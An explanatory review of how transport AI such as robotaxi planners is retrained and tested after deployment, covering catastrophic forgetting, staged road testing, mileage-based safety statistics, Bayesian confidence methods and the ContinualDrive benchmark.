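# Continual learning and real-world testing for deployed AI in transportation: what the evidence supports

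## How a transport AI is updated and tested after it enters service

Continual learning in transport means further training a driving system or similar model on data that arrive after it enters service, while trying to preserve what it already does well. It matters most for robotaxis, automated buses and driver-assistance software in private cars. Aviation regulators are working out how it could apply to aircraft. Each of these systems contains at least one model, a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A planner, for example, uses the positions of nearby road users to compute a path for the car over the next few seconds. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's error on a set of examples.

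A model's parameters are learned rather than written by hand, so engineers cannot tell what an update has changed by reading them. An engineer who fixes a line of ordinary code usually knows which behaviour it affects, but retraining can affect all of a model's behaviour. A new version may brake more smoothly on average and still fail at a junction that the deployed model, the version now in service, handled well. Engineers call this a regression, and much of the testing of updates is a search for regressions.

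### Three kinds of updating

People say that a fleet "learns" when they mean any of three practices, and the risks differ a good deal between them.

Most companies update a transport AI by issuing fixed releases. Vehicles record data, engineers retrain the model on computers elsewhere, and the company checks the new version before sending it out. The model's parameters then do not change until the next release. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for updated driving planners, similarly defines a post-deployment update as an offline update of the deployed model with newly logged data and no learning on the vehicle.

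Bounded self-adjustment is much narrower, because the large driving model stays frozen while software on the vehicle tunes a few numbers that have a physical meaning. The notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, a version of the driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, describe a small program that learns each car's steering lag, the time the car takes to reach the sideways acceleration that the software commands. The lag varies even between cars of the same model, so central retraining could not supply one value that suits every car. Comma.ai first had the program compute the lag without using the result. After checking the data that came back, the company switched on the live values in *openpilot 0.10*. The small range keeps this practice manageable, because engineers can reject any value too far from the factory figure and test the steering at both ends of the permitted range before any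 car uses it.

In full online learning, the driving model changes while it runs, with no release step. Two buses that leave the depot with identical software in the morning may be running different, untested models by evening.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which doesn't change in operation, from "learning" AI, which does. A designer may retrain learned AI on in-service data, but each new version goes through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the system can be updated. With learning AI, nobody can qualify each version, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a research topic and warns that such a system may pick up anomalous or inaccurate information and get worse. Read strictly, the FAA's definition also counts the steering-lag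 program as learning AI, since a number changes in operation. But a neural network that keeps learning poses a different engineering problem, because no test can cover every setting its millions of parameters might reach.

Nearly all the evidence about large road fleets, including crash records and recalls, concerns fixed releases. There is less evidence from field use of bounded self-adjustment, and the evidence on full online learning of a driving model comes mostly from experiments.

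### Why a model in service needs updating

A model's error rate can rise without any change to the model when the conditions it operates in differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. Suppose a car makes one serious error per 100,000 km on dry roads and ten on snow. The same software would make 1.09 errors per 100,000 km in a city where 1% of driving is on snow, and 2.8 in a city where 20% is. Other shifts are harder to quantify, such as a new type of scooter, a redrawn junction, or local drivers learning that the robotaxi always yields.

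Developers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive. In its account of its safety methods, the robotaxi company Waymo (2020) uses the definition from the engineering association SAE, which includes restrictions on geography and time of day as well as road features. Approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may therefore require a different analysis from approval for streets with mixed speeds. In aviation, the European Union's safety agency, EASA, similarly wants an operating domain defined for the whole system and a design domain for the machine-learned part inside it. Traffic within a declared domain still changes, though, and EASA says a main challenge is gaining confidence that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen.

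Some failures occur without any shift in conditions, because the training data held too few examples of a situation that was always present. *DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for updating the planners of automated buses, reports that human takeovers on fixed routes cluster at particular spots, such as unprotected left turns and narrow merges. These takeovers record what the planner gets wrong there, which a fixed collection of human driving does not. But they are few, and a planner retrained directly on them tends to overfit and become unstable elsewhere.

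### The retraining loop

The standard way to update a transport AI in service is a loop that engineers call a data engine or data flywheel. They log, select and label data, then train, test, release and monitor the model, and then start again. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025), which presents an open-source version, reports that large data engines started in autonomous driving, where fleets already existed to collect the data.

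Most driving is uneventful, and storage and labelling cost money, so it makes sense to select data while logging it. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends using software on the vehicle to trigger recording when it detects emergency braking, sharp turns or close encounters, and to prioritise near misses. Labelling then attaches the right answer to each recording. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe models off the vehicle that mark objects, lanes and traffic lights automatically, followed by quality checks. For a planner, the right answer is often what the human did, but what the human does after a takeover may be an emergency manoeuvre that no planner should imitate. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the moments before the takeover, when the planner's mistake usually begins.

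Training usually starts from the deployed parameters. In the bus system, the new planner is trained simultaneously to copy the human corrections, to distinguish safe from unsafe variants of the same scene, and to stay close to the deployed planner. The software creates these variants by altering the recorded scene, for example by inserting a slow vehicle ahead of the bus, so that each takeover provides more training examples.

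The candidate then faces an acceptance test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots as well as vehicles, writes the step as

π(k+1) = Accept(candidate, π(k); E),

where π(k) is the model now in use and E is a set of evaluation scenarios. The candidate replaces π(k) only if it does better on E in closed loop, that is, with its own outputs moving the vehicle. Yang and colleagues check both ordinary driving and takeover cases, and if the candidate fails, the buses keep the old planner and go on logging. Such a rule depends heavily on E, since a regression in a situation that E lacks will pass unnoticed. One remedy is to let the tests grow with the data. In Tesla's data engine, as *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes it, newly collected data lead to new unit tests as well as new labels.

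After release, engineers monitor the model for new failures and repeat the loop. The end-to-end driving survey also recommends keeping a version history of the data that records each batch's source and filtering rules. Without one, engineers would struggle to trace a regression to the data that caused it. The loop is intended to improve the model progressively, and Abbaspour and colleagues write that it does. But retraining can also remove abilities, and Li and colleagues measured cases in which it did.

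### Catastrophic forgetting

A sharp loss of this kind, where training on new data damages performance on old data, is called catastrophic forgetting. A model with two parameters is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose the model predicts braking distance at one fixed speed as a + b·s, where s is 0 on a dry road and 1 on snow. The true distances are 30 m on dry roads and 90 m on snow. Training on dry roads alone brings a to 30 but leaves b at its starting value of 0, because s is always 0 on dry roads and b therefore has no effect on the error.

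In winter, engineers train the model on snow data only. At first it predicts 30 m on snow, where the true distance is 90 m. The two parameters affect the snow prediction equally, so training raises both by the same amount and stops at a = 60 and b = 30. The snow prediction is now correct, but the dry prediction has doubled to 60 m, so the car brakes much too early on dry roads. If engineers then retrain on dry data in spring, a returns to 30, b stays at 30, and the snow prediction drops to 60 m, which is 30 m too short.

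The model could have fit both surfaces with a = 30 and b = 60. Training on snow didn't reach that solution because there were no dry examples to keep a from changing.

In replay, engineers supply the missing examples by mixing stored dry-road data into the snow training. Only a = 30 with b = 60 then fits both sets of data without error. *SPARS* (2026), a paper on a different kind of method, still counts replay among the most effective strategies. However, replay requires storing the old data or generating a substitute, which limited memory or privacy rules may prevent.

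A different approach restricts how the parameters can change, without using the old data. One version adds a penalty for changing parameters that matter to the old task. In the example, a penalty on a alone leads to the right answer. With an equal penalty on both parameters, given the same weight as the snow error, training ends at a = 50 and b = 20, which gives 50 m for dry roads and 70 m for snow, both wrong. The method therefore needs a good estimate of which parameters matter, and *SPARS* points out that conventional versions rate each one separately. Penalties also accumulate with each new task. *H2C* (2025), on continual learning for predicting the paths of other road users, warns that they may saturate a network, leaving it little capacity to learn.

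Gradient projection is stricter because it removes from each training step the component that would alter outputs on old data, so in this example a stays at 30 and only b rises. In real networks, the removal is incomplete. In one run that Li and colleagues traced, about 10% of the update in one set of layers was still in the directions that projection was meant to remove, because the optimiser changes the step after the raw gradient is projected.

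Engineers can also freeze the old parameters and add new ones. A third parameter, c = 60, that applies only on snow would fix the snow prediction without changing the dry one. But the model grows with every addition, and the system also has to detect snow. If it mistakes a wet road for a snowy one, it will use the wrong parameters.

*Expanding the Classical V-Model* argues that offline updates with checks before deployment reduce the risk of forgetting. Training off the vehicle gives engineers time to find forgetting before the update is deployed, but does not itself prevent it.

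### From simulation to public service

The easiest check on an update is open-loop testing, which compares the model's outputs with recorded driving. The recording stays the same whatever the model chooses, so the test cannot show whether a small error would lead the car into a situation the human driver avoided. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how much open-loop testing can miss. The driving model AutoVLA was trained in open loop on failure cases to reduce collisions with pedestrians, but its rate of such collisions in closed-loop tests, where its choices affect what happens next, rose from 0.356 to 0.749. Further training in closed loop lowered the rate to 0.123. The scenarios centred on conflicts with pedestrians, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

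Closed-loop testing usually begins in simulation, where the model's own choices affect what happens next. Testers can run thousands of scenes that would be rare or dangerous on a road, and can put the old and new versions through exactly the same scene. They cannot tell from the simulation whether its tyres, sensors and pedestrians resemble real ones.

Closed-course tests use the real vehicle, with its actual braking, sensor noise and delays, but everyone on the course follows a script. Waymo also uses these tests to check its simulator, by comparing simulated hard braking with what the car does. The course also permits manoeuvres too risky for traffic. *EDGAR* (2023), a paper on a research car, describes a mode used only in test areas that lifts the software's limits on acceleration and allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

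Shadow mode tests the new model in unscripted traffic by running it on a vehicle in ordinary use without letting it control anything. On the EDGAR car, the equivalent "ghost mode" runs with every actuator interface electronically separated. Engineers compare the model's choices with those of the human driver, and *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes how the same comparison can supply training data. Shadow mode can test the model in many real situations at little risk. But it has the same weakness as open-loop testing, because the vehicle never goes where the new model would have taken it. A disagreement between the model and the driver also doesn't show which was right.

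In tests on public roads with a safety driver, the software controls the car among people who react to it. A pedestrian may hesitate because the car hesitated, and no recording contains that interaction. When the safety driver takes over, however, nobody knows whether a crash would otherwise have followed. Waymo estimates this by simulating the moments after each takeover, so the result depends partly on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved.

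Driverless operation with staff on board tests how the car copes without a safety driver. It must now deal with its own faults, for example by stopping safely after a sensor fails. A limited public service then brings in passengers who are less forgiving than employees and who choose awkward pick-up points, open doors at bad moments and travel when and where they like. Wider service adds much more driving, which is the only way to encounter very rare events as often as they naturally occur. It can also reveal failures that a small fleet would not show, such as dozens of cars with the same software stopping at the same blocked junction.

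In practice the stages overlap. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) notes that Waymo can add rare scenarios it discovers to its closed-course tests, and road driving also supplies scenarios for the simulator. The sequence of stages also describes a system's first deployment better than its later updates. A company with cars already in public service has to decide how many stages a new version must repeat. Waymo requires a separate readiness decision for every new software version and applies the closest scrutiny to the step to driverless operation.

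A safety case ties such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Waymo discusses, the developer states goals, argues that the system meets them and attaches the evidence. The aim is to avoid unreasonable risk, since no form of transport is risk-free. A safety case for a driverless service might claim that the car detects pedestrians at night, and support the claim with simulation results, closed-course trials and a record of night driving. This evidence comes from particular versions of the software. After an update, the old version's driving record supports the claim for the new version only if someone can argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is hard to do for a retrained network.

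## What test mileage can prove, and how an update affects the proof

Deaths are rare even when people drive, so a company that wants to show from its driving record alone that its cars are safe has to drive a very large number of miles. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. Kalra and Paddock used that rate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, to calculate how many test miles a driverless car would need. Their best-known answer, 275 million miles, assumes that the car's software doesn't change during the test.

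### Miles without a death

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and suppose that F is the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n, which for so small an F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). Kalra and Paddock want a clean run so long that a car no safer than the average human driver would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives

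n = ln(20) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to drive the required miles. Calculating the probability that the car is as safe as a human driver would also require knowing how likely it was to be safe before the test. The formula doesn't include that, so the result doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the car is as safe as a human driver, although people often read it that way.

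A car twice as safe as the human average would still cause about 1.5 deaths per 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of completing the test without a death. A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The 1.09 figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. The formula requires independent events, and deaths are not quite independent because some crashes kill several people. The rate of fatal crashes is a little lower, so showing that a car matches it would take a little more driving.

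Measuring a car's death rate takes much longer than showing that the rate is below a limit. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths recorded, and an estimate within 20% of the true rate needs (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many people had died. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a car 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

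| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A car 20% better than human drivers is in fact better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

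Injuries and minor crashes are common enough to measure, but the figures for human drivers are less reliable because many people don't report crashes. Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 190 reported. The death rate from human driving also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

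Updates cause a more basic problem because a retrained model has a new F. Suppose the 100-car fleet receives a new release every month, so each release drives about 1.8 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the record supports only the claim that the release causes deaths at less than about 150 times the human rate. To finish 275 million miles within the month, the company would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night.

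If the company instead added up the miles of 150 successive releases, it would be measuring their average safety, and 149 of them would no longer be on the road. Even if the newest release were ten times as dangerous as the others, its one month of driving would barely change the average.

Aviation faced the same difficulty decades earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of two aerospace papers published more than twenty years before theirs. In the same exchange, Philip Koopman, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and was the primary author of UL 4600, called the 2016 calculation dated because much work had since explored its limits.

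Safety requirements in aviation are much harder to demonstrate through operation alone. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite the requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Western aviation regulators don't ask for this demonstration for software, and accept evidence that the developers followed good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator requires both good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, an approach Bishop and colleagues consider more realistic. Under either approach, someone has to decide how much weight to give the evidence from before operation.

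### Adding what the engineers already know

Bayesian inference can take that earlier evidence into account. Before the test, an assessor states how probable various failure rates are. These probabilities are called the prior, and the calculation revises them as the miles accumulate. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor can justify all of those numbers. People tend to use a mathematically convenient curve instead, which may add confidence that no evidence supports.

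In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the properties of the prior that the evidence supports, then calculates the least favourable prior with those properties.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give an example that is simple enough to follow by hand. They round the human death rate to 10⁻⁸ per mile. An assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car achieves 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times better, and says nothing about the other 10%. The least favourable assumption puts that 10% just above 10⁻⁸, where the car is bad enough to miss the requirement but still good enough to produce long clean runs. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is acceptable and wants 19 to 1, which is 95%. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by e^(10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰), so the distance needed is

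ln(19/9) / (0.99 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 75.5 million miles.

The classical formula would require 300 million miles at the same rounded rate. The reduction in mileage comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is hard to justify with simulations and closed-course trials.

### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues ask how much further a fleet can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. This is less demanding than establishing the car's lifetime failure rate. A mishap is whatever event the assessor chooses, such as a crash caused by the self-driving system. The amount of further operation is called the confidence horizon. It suits staged deployment, because a company that has reached one stage needs to justify only the next.

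Let Pp be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, let y be the chance that the fault stays hidden throughout the operation so far. Now consider a future period k times as long as the past one. The chance that the fault stays hidden through both periods is y^(k+1), so the chance that it stays hidden in the past and then shows itself is y − y^(k+1). The clean record could have come from a faultless system or from a faulty one that has not yet failed, and its total probability is Pp + (1 − Pp)y. Dividing one by the other gives the risk of a mishap in the future period:

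risk = (1 − Pp)(y − y^(k+1)) / (Pp + (1 − Pp)y).

Nobody knows y, so the conservative choice is the value that makes the risk greatest. A mixture of several values can't give a greater risk, because its risk is a weighted average of the risks for each value.

Take Pp = 0.9 and k = 5. A severe fault, with only a 10% chance of having stayed hidden, gives a risk of 1.1%, because it would probably have shown itself already. A very rare fault, with a 99% chance of having stayed hidden, gives 0.5%, because it will probably stay hidden for the next period too. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9 = 5.4y⁵ + 0.5y⁶, which holds at about y = 0.69. The risk there is

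0.1 × (0.690 − 0.108) / 0.969 ≈ 0.060.

The assessor can therefore be 94% confident that the fleet will have no mishap over a future distance five times what it has already driven. If the fleet has driven a million kilometres, the fault that should most concern the assessor is one that causes a mishap about every 2.7 million kilometres.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the requirement. Bishop and colleagues treat the 94% as close enough to 95% when they introduce the method, but their table of exact values gives k = 3 for Pp = 0.9 and 95% confidence. Raising the confidence from 94% to 95% therefore shortens the horizon by two-fifths, from k = 5 to k = 3. To keep k = 5 at 95% confidence, the assessor would have to start from Pp = 0.92.

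The same table shows how much the driving adds to the final confidence. For a future period as long as the past one, an assessor who starts at 82% can reach 95%. For a period a hundred times as long, the assessor has to start at about 95%, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

### How fleet growth uses up the horizon

The horizon is measured in operation, such as vehicle-months, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If the fleet size stays constant and k = 5, one clean year supports operation for the next five years.

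Now suppose that a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. The fleet's size grows in proportion to time t, and its accumulated operation grows in proportion to t². If h is the horizon in calendar time, past and future operation together must equal k + 1 times past operation:

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

For k = 5 the factor is 1.45, so each clean year adds about a year and a half to the horizon. The production rate cancels out of the formula, so production affects the horizon only when its rate changes. If the company doubles production after five clean years, the horizon immediately falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. If it quadruples production, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and does not return to 7.2 until about year eight.

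Exponential growth is harsher still, and companies that are expanding quickly tend to think in those terms. If a fleet doubles every year, its accumulated operation soon does too. Growing that total by a factor of k + 1 = 6 takes log₂(6), or about 2.6 years. The horizon stays at about 2.6 years however long the fleet has operated without a mishap, because the fleet's yearly operation grows as fast as its accumulated experience.

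Bishop and colleagues consider a pilot of five vehicles in a restricted setting. After 24 months the pilot has accumulated 120 vehicle-months, which at k = 5 support another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use those up. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, that time drops to about ten months. Starting at three a month and moving to ten a year later keeps it above 15 months. A decision-maker can use such figures to choose a growth rate that always leaves the fleet time to gather new evidence before the old evidence runs out.

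### Where the calculation stops working

Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible to claim a 90% chance that a vehicle has no dangerous fault when the vehicle has a narrow task in a controlled place, such as a truck in an open-cast mine. There, a simple, separate safety monitor can stop the vehicle, and engineers can verify the monitor thoroughly. The researchers don't recommend making this claim for a robotaxi, and few engineers would.

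For cars on public roads, they suggest starting from a weaker claim, that the failure rate is probably below some small bound. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident during testing. That gives k = 3, meaning that the driving already done supports three times as much further driving. If one test car drives for a month, three drive in the next and nine in the third, the total is 13 vehicle-months. This supports another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

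This works because 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 km each would add a risk of only 1% even if the car's failure rate were exactly at the bound. Over longer periods the bound starts to matter. If the assessor's bound is one failure per thousand trips, even a billion trips without a failure will not lower the prediction below that rate. The assessor needs other evidence, such as more simulation or formal checks of particular functions, to justify a lower bound.

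A single mishap ends the calculation, because it proves that the system had a fault. This is reasonable early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in the first 100,000, something is probably wrong. Ending the calculation after a mishap becomes useless later, because even a car that meets its target will eventually crash. After very long operation, engineers can estimate the crash rate from the crashes. Bishop and colleagues had no method yet for the period in between, when there have been one or two mishaps.

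The calculation is also valid only if future driving resembles past driving. A summer test record doesn't show how often a vehicle will fail in winter, and one test car cannot sample every district that a later fleet will serve. The failure rate must stay the same too, so for road vehicles the calculation applies only to the short periods between upgrades.

### Carrying evidence across an update

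Engineers call a record of safe past use "proven in use" evidence. According to Salako and colleagues, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under this rule, a robotaxi with monthly software releases would have to start again from zero each month in accumulating miles that count as evidence.

Salako and colleagues find this too strict. They agree that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but say this rarely happens, so the old record should count for something. In their method, the assessor states a "confidence in improvement", the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The calculation then combines the clean miles of both versions, using the least favourable prior consistent with φ and with the assessor's confidence in each version separately.

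How high φ can justifiably be depends on what the engineers changed. The argument for a high φ is strongest when they only add a safety monitor that can stop the vehicle. Whenever the new system fails, the old one would have failed too, so the failure rate should not rise unless the monitor has an unforeseen side effect. The argument is weaker when they remove a known defect, because repairs sometimes introduce new defects. Salako and colleagues would then base φ on how often similar repairs have made things worse.

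Retraining a driving model has neither advantage, because the new version may fail in situations the old one handled. A company would have to estimate φ from its past releases. If 3 of the last 60 turned out less safe than the versions they replaced, φ would be 0.95. But the company could hardly tell whether a release had changed the rate of deaths, since detecting a 20% difference takes billions of miles. It would have to judge past releases by simulated collisions, near misses or hard braking, and φ would be reliable only to the extent that those measures predict serious crashes.

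Suppose, all the same, that φ is 0.95. As before, the assessor is 90% confident that each version achieves 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile and wants 95% confidence that the new one is below 10⁻⁸. One of Salako and colleagues' formulas then gives these distances:

| Clean miles driven by the old version | Clean miles the new version still needs |
|---|---|
| Old record left out | 75.5 million |
| 10 million | 76 million |
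| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A long record for the old version can replace more than three-quarters of the testing the new version would otherwise need. A short record doesn't help, and in this formula it slightly reduces confidence in the new version. The least favourable prior includes a small chance that the old version was very unreliable and the new one is good. The old version's first failure-free miles rule out that possibility, which had contributed to the assessor's confidence in the new version.

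Fatality-free miles driven by the old version raise the assessor's confidence only up to about 460 million, after which more of them lower it. Under slightly different assumptions, the turning point can be as high as 529 million. Confidence falls because of the 5% chance that the new version is worse. The least favourable prior assigns that 5% to the case where the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the requirement. The longer the old version drives without a death, the more likely it is to have been almost perfect, so this case gets more weight.

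Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to that belief, since experience would not normally support it. An assessor with evidence against it can add a further constraint. But the belief isn't obviously absurd for a retrained network, because the better the deployed model is, the less room an update has to improve it and the more room it has to make it worse.

If the assessor's confidence in improvement, φ, is lower than the confidence that each version meets its target, raising φ a little does not change the result. A vague assurance that the update is probably fine therefore cannot reduce the testing.

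The method also assumes that neither version has failed. Engineers make many updates because the deployed model did something wrong, and in those cases the old record contains at least one failure. Salako and colleagues left that case to later work. They warn that the result may be too optimistic if engineers repair a system after a failure and assess it afresh while ignoring what the failure revealed about their earlier assumptions.

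### Changed conditions and vague failure records

Two papers from August 2026 extend this approach. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car whose software stays the same while its driving conditions change. The car has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will fail no more often than before. The assessor is also 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim that the warm-season rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

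With 200 clean warm-season scenarios alone, the reported confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the colder months raises it to 0.899, after which the gain levels off. Those 1,000 old scenarios replace an estimated 120 new warm-season ones.

Those confidence figures look too high for a worst case. An assessor might give a 70% chance to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in both seasons, and 10% to each of three other possibilities: no failures in the cold and a rate just over the limit in the warm; a rate just over the limit in both; and constant failure in the cold with a rate of 1 in 10,000 in the warm. This prior satisfies all three of the paper's constraints, but after the same 1,200 clean scenarios it gives a confidence of only 0.847. The general finding that old evidence helps up to a point agrees with Salako and colleagues' results, but the exchange rate of 1,000 for 120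 needs checking before anyone relies on it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that do contain failures. It considers a monitor that either lets the car's plan go ahead or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

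The difference has no effect until a failure occurs, but then it can be enormous. In one comparison, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one wrong one. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs around 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed would calculate. With a weaker starting assumption about the two types, no amount of further operation is enough for the assessor who knows the type of failure.

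A less detailed log can lead to more confidence in a monitor, because a good monitor might make nearly all of its few errors by intervening needlessly. Such a monitor would almost never miss a danger, so a log that shows a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. But a good monitor could easily have produced a log that shows only "one failure", without giving the type. For vague logs, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest.

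They also looked at what happens when the outcome of one decision can depend on the outcome of the previous one. A clean run then builds confidence at first, but in their example confidence eventually falls towards zero if the run continues. Road conditions persist, so a long clean run may come from a long spell of easy driving. Their figures are for a single component, not crash rates for a car, and they also apply only between significant updates.

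### Deploying early so that the fleet can learn

If testing cannot establish beforehand how safe driverless cars are, one response is to release cars that are probably a little safer than human drivers and let them improve in use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argued that waiting for perfection would leave far-from-perfect human drivers at the wheel. A year later, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves quantified the argument in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*.

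RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of US driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and they do 80% of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

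The argument relies partly on the claim that the cars improve faster the more they drive. A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on this claim. Suppose that 37,000 people would die each year without driverless cars, and that the cars' share of driving rises in a straight line to 80% and stays there. By 2070, the early cars will have driven the equivalent of 24 years of all US driving, and the late ones 12 years. If the early cars improve as RAND supposes, they save about 780,000 lives and the late ones about 400,000. The ratio is close to RAND's, but the totals are lower, in part because RAND also assumes that people travel more over time.

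If the early cars instead stay 10% safer than human drivers, they save only about 90,000 lives, and waiting is a much better policy. To save as many lives as waiting would, they have to be 45% safer on average over all the miles they drive. Waiting was not the better policy in any of the 500 scenarios, presumably because none of them combined early cars that stayed only 10% safer with later cars that were nearly perfect when introduced.

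The rate of improvement is an input to the model. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists safety over time and the ability to upgrade cars among the factors that a user sets. The page for RAND's online version, *Enemy of Good* (2017), describes the forces involved as "deeply uncertain". The model can therefore be used to work out what would have to be true for early deployment to save lives, but it cannot show that fleets improve with use.

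There is reason to expect that they would, because a large fleet meets more unusual situations and engineers can train on them. But training on them can also make a model worse, as happened with AutoVLA. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may bring diminishing gains, or may only make the failure rate fluctuate without a lasting decline. Upgrading a whole fleet at once helps a good update save lives sooner, but it also spreads a regression to every car.

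A company also can't easily check whether its updates are making the fleet safer. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive about 92 million miles per death, so engineers mostly have to learn from near misses and minor crashes. An update could reduce these without addressing the causes of fatal crashes. Confirming a 20% lower death rate takes 11 billion miles, and the company will have replaced the update many times before the fleet drives that far.

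The starting condition is no easier to verify. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that showing a car is 10% safer than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. Kalra thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after an early crash could stop the whole industry. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro at the time, and says neither he nor the company influenced the work.

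In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman regards a net reduction in statistical harm as only the starting point for calling a car safe enough. This matters for updates as well as first releases. An update that prevented ten passenger deaths and caused three pedestrian deaths would count as an improvement in RAND's model, which adds up lives, but a regulator or the pedestrians might well reject it.

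## Benchmark experiments on forgetting in updated driving models

A company cannot tell from a month of crash data whether a new release is safer, but it can run the old and new versions through the same scenes and look for regressions.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published such a comparison for two driving planners, in the benchmark *ContinualDrive*. Other researchers have run related experiments on models that describe road scenes, predict the paths of other vehicles or detect objects.

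### The ContinualDrive experiment

Li and colleagues trained the starting version of PlanTF, which has about 2 million parameters, themselves. For Diffusion Planner, which has about 6 million, they used the weights its developers had published. Both planners take the positions of nearby road users, a map and a route as input, rather than camera images. The starting version of each planner represents the deployed model, although both are research models rather than software from a working fleet.

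The new data came from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs. The researchers sorted 413,939 samples into seven groups by type of scene, then trained each planner on one group after another to simulate new data arriving from a fleet. The groups are named after situations such as "waiting for a pedestrian to cross" and "stationary in traffic", but in five of the seven, fewer than 5% of the training samples show the named situation. In the group named after pick-up and drop-off areas, the training scenes are all car-park scenes, while most of the test scenes show real pick-ups and drop-offs.

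They compared four ways of updating:

- Full fine-tuning changes all of the planner's parameters.
- Adapter training freezes the planner and trains small extra layers, which add 1.6% to PlanTF's parameter count and 0.6% to Diffusion Planner's.
- Adapters with replay also train on 512 stored samples from each earlier group.
- Adapters with gradient projection remove the part of each training step that would most affect earlier groups.

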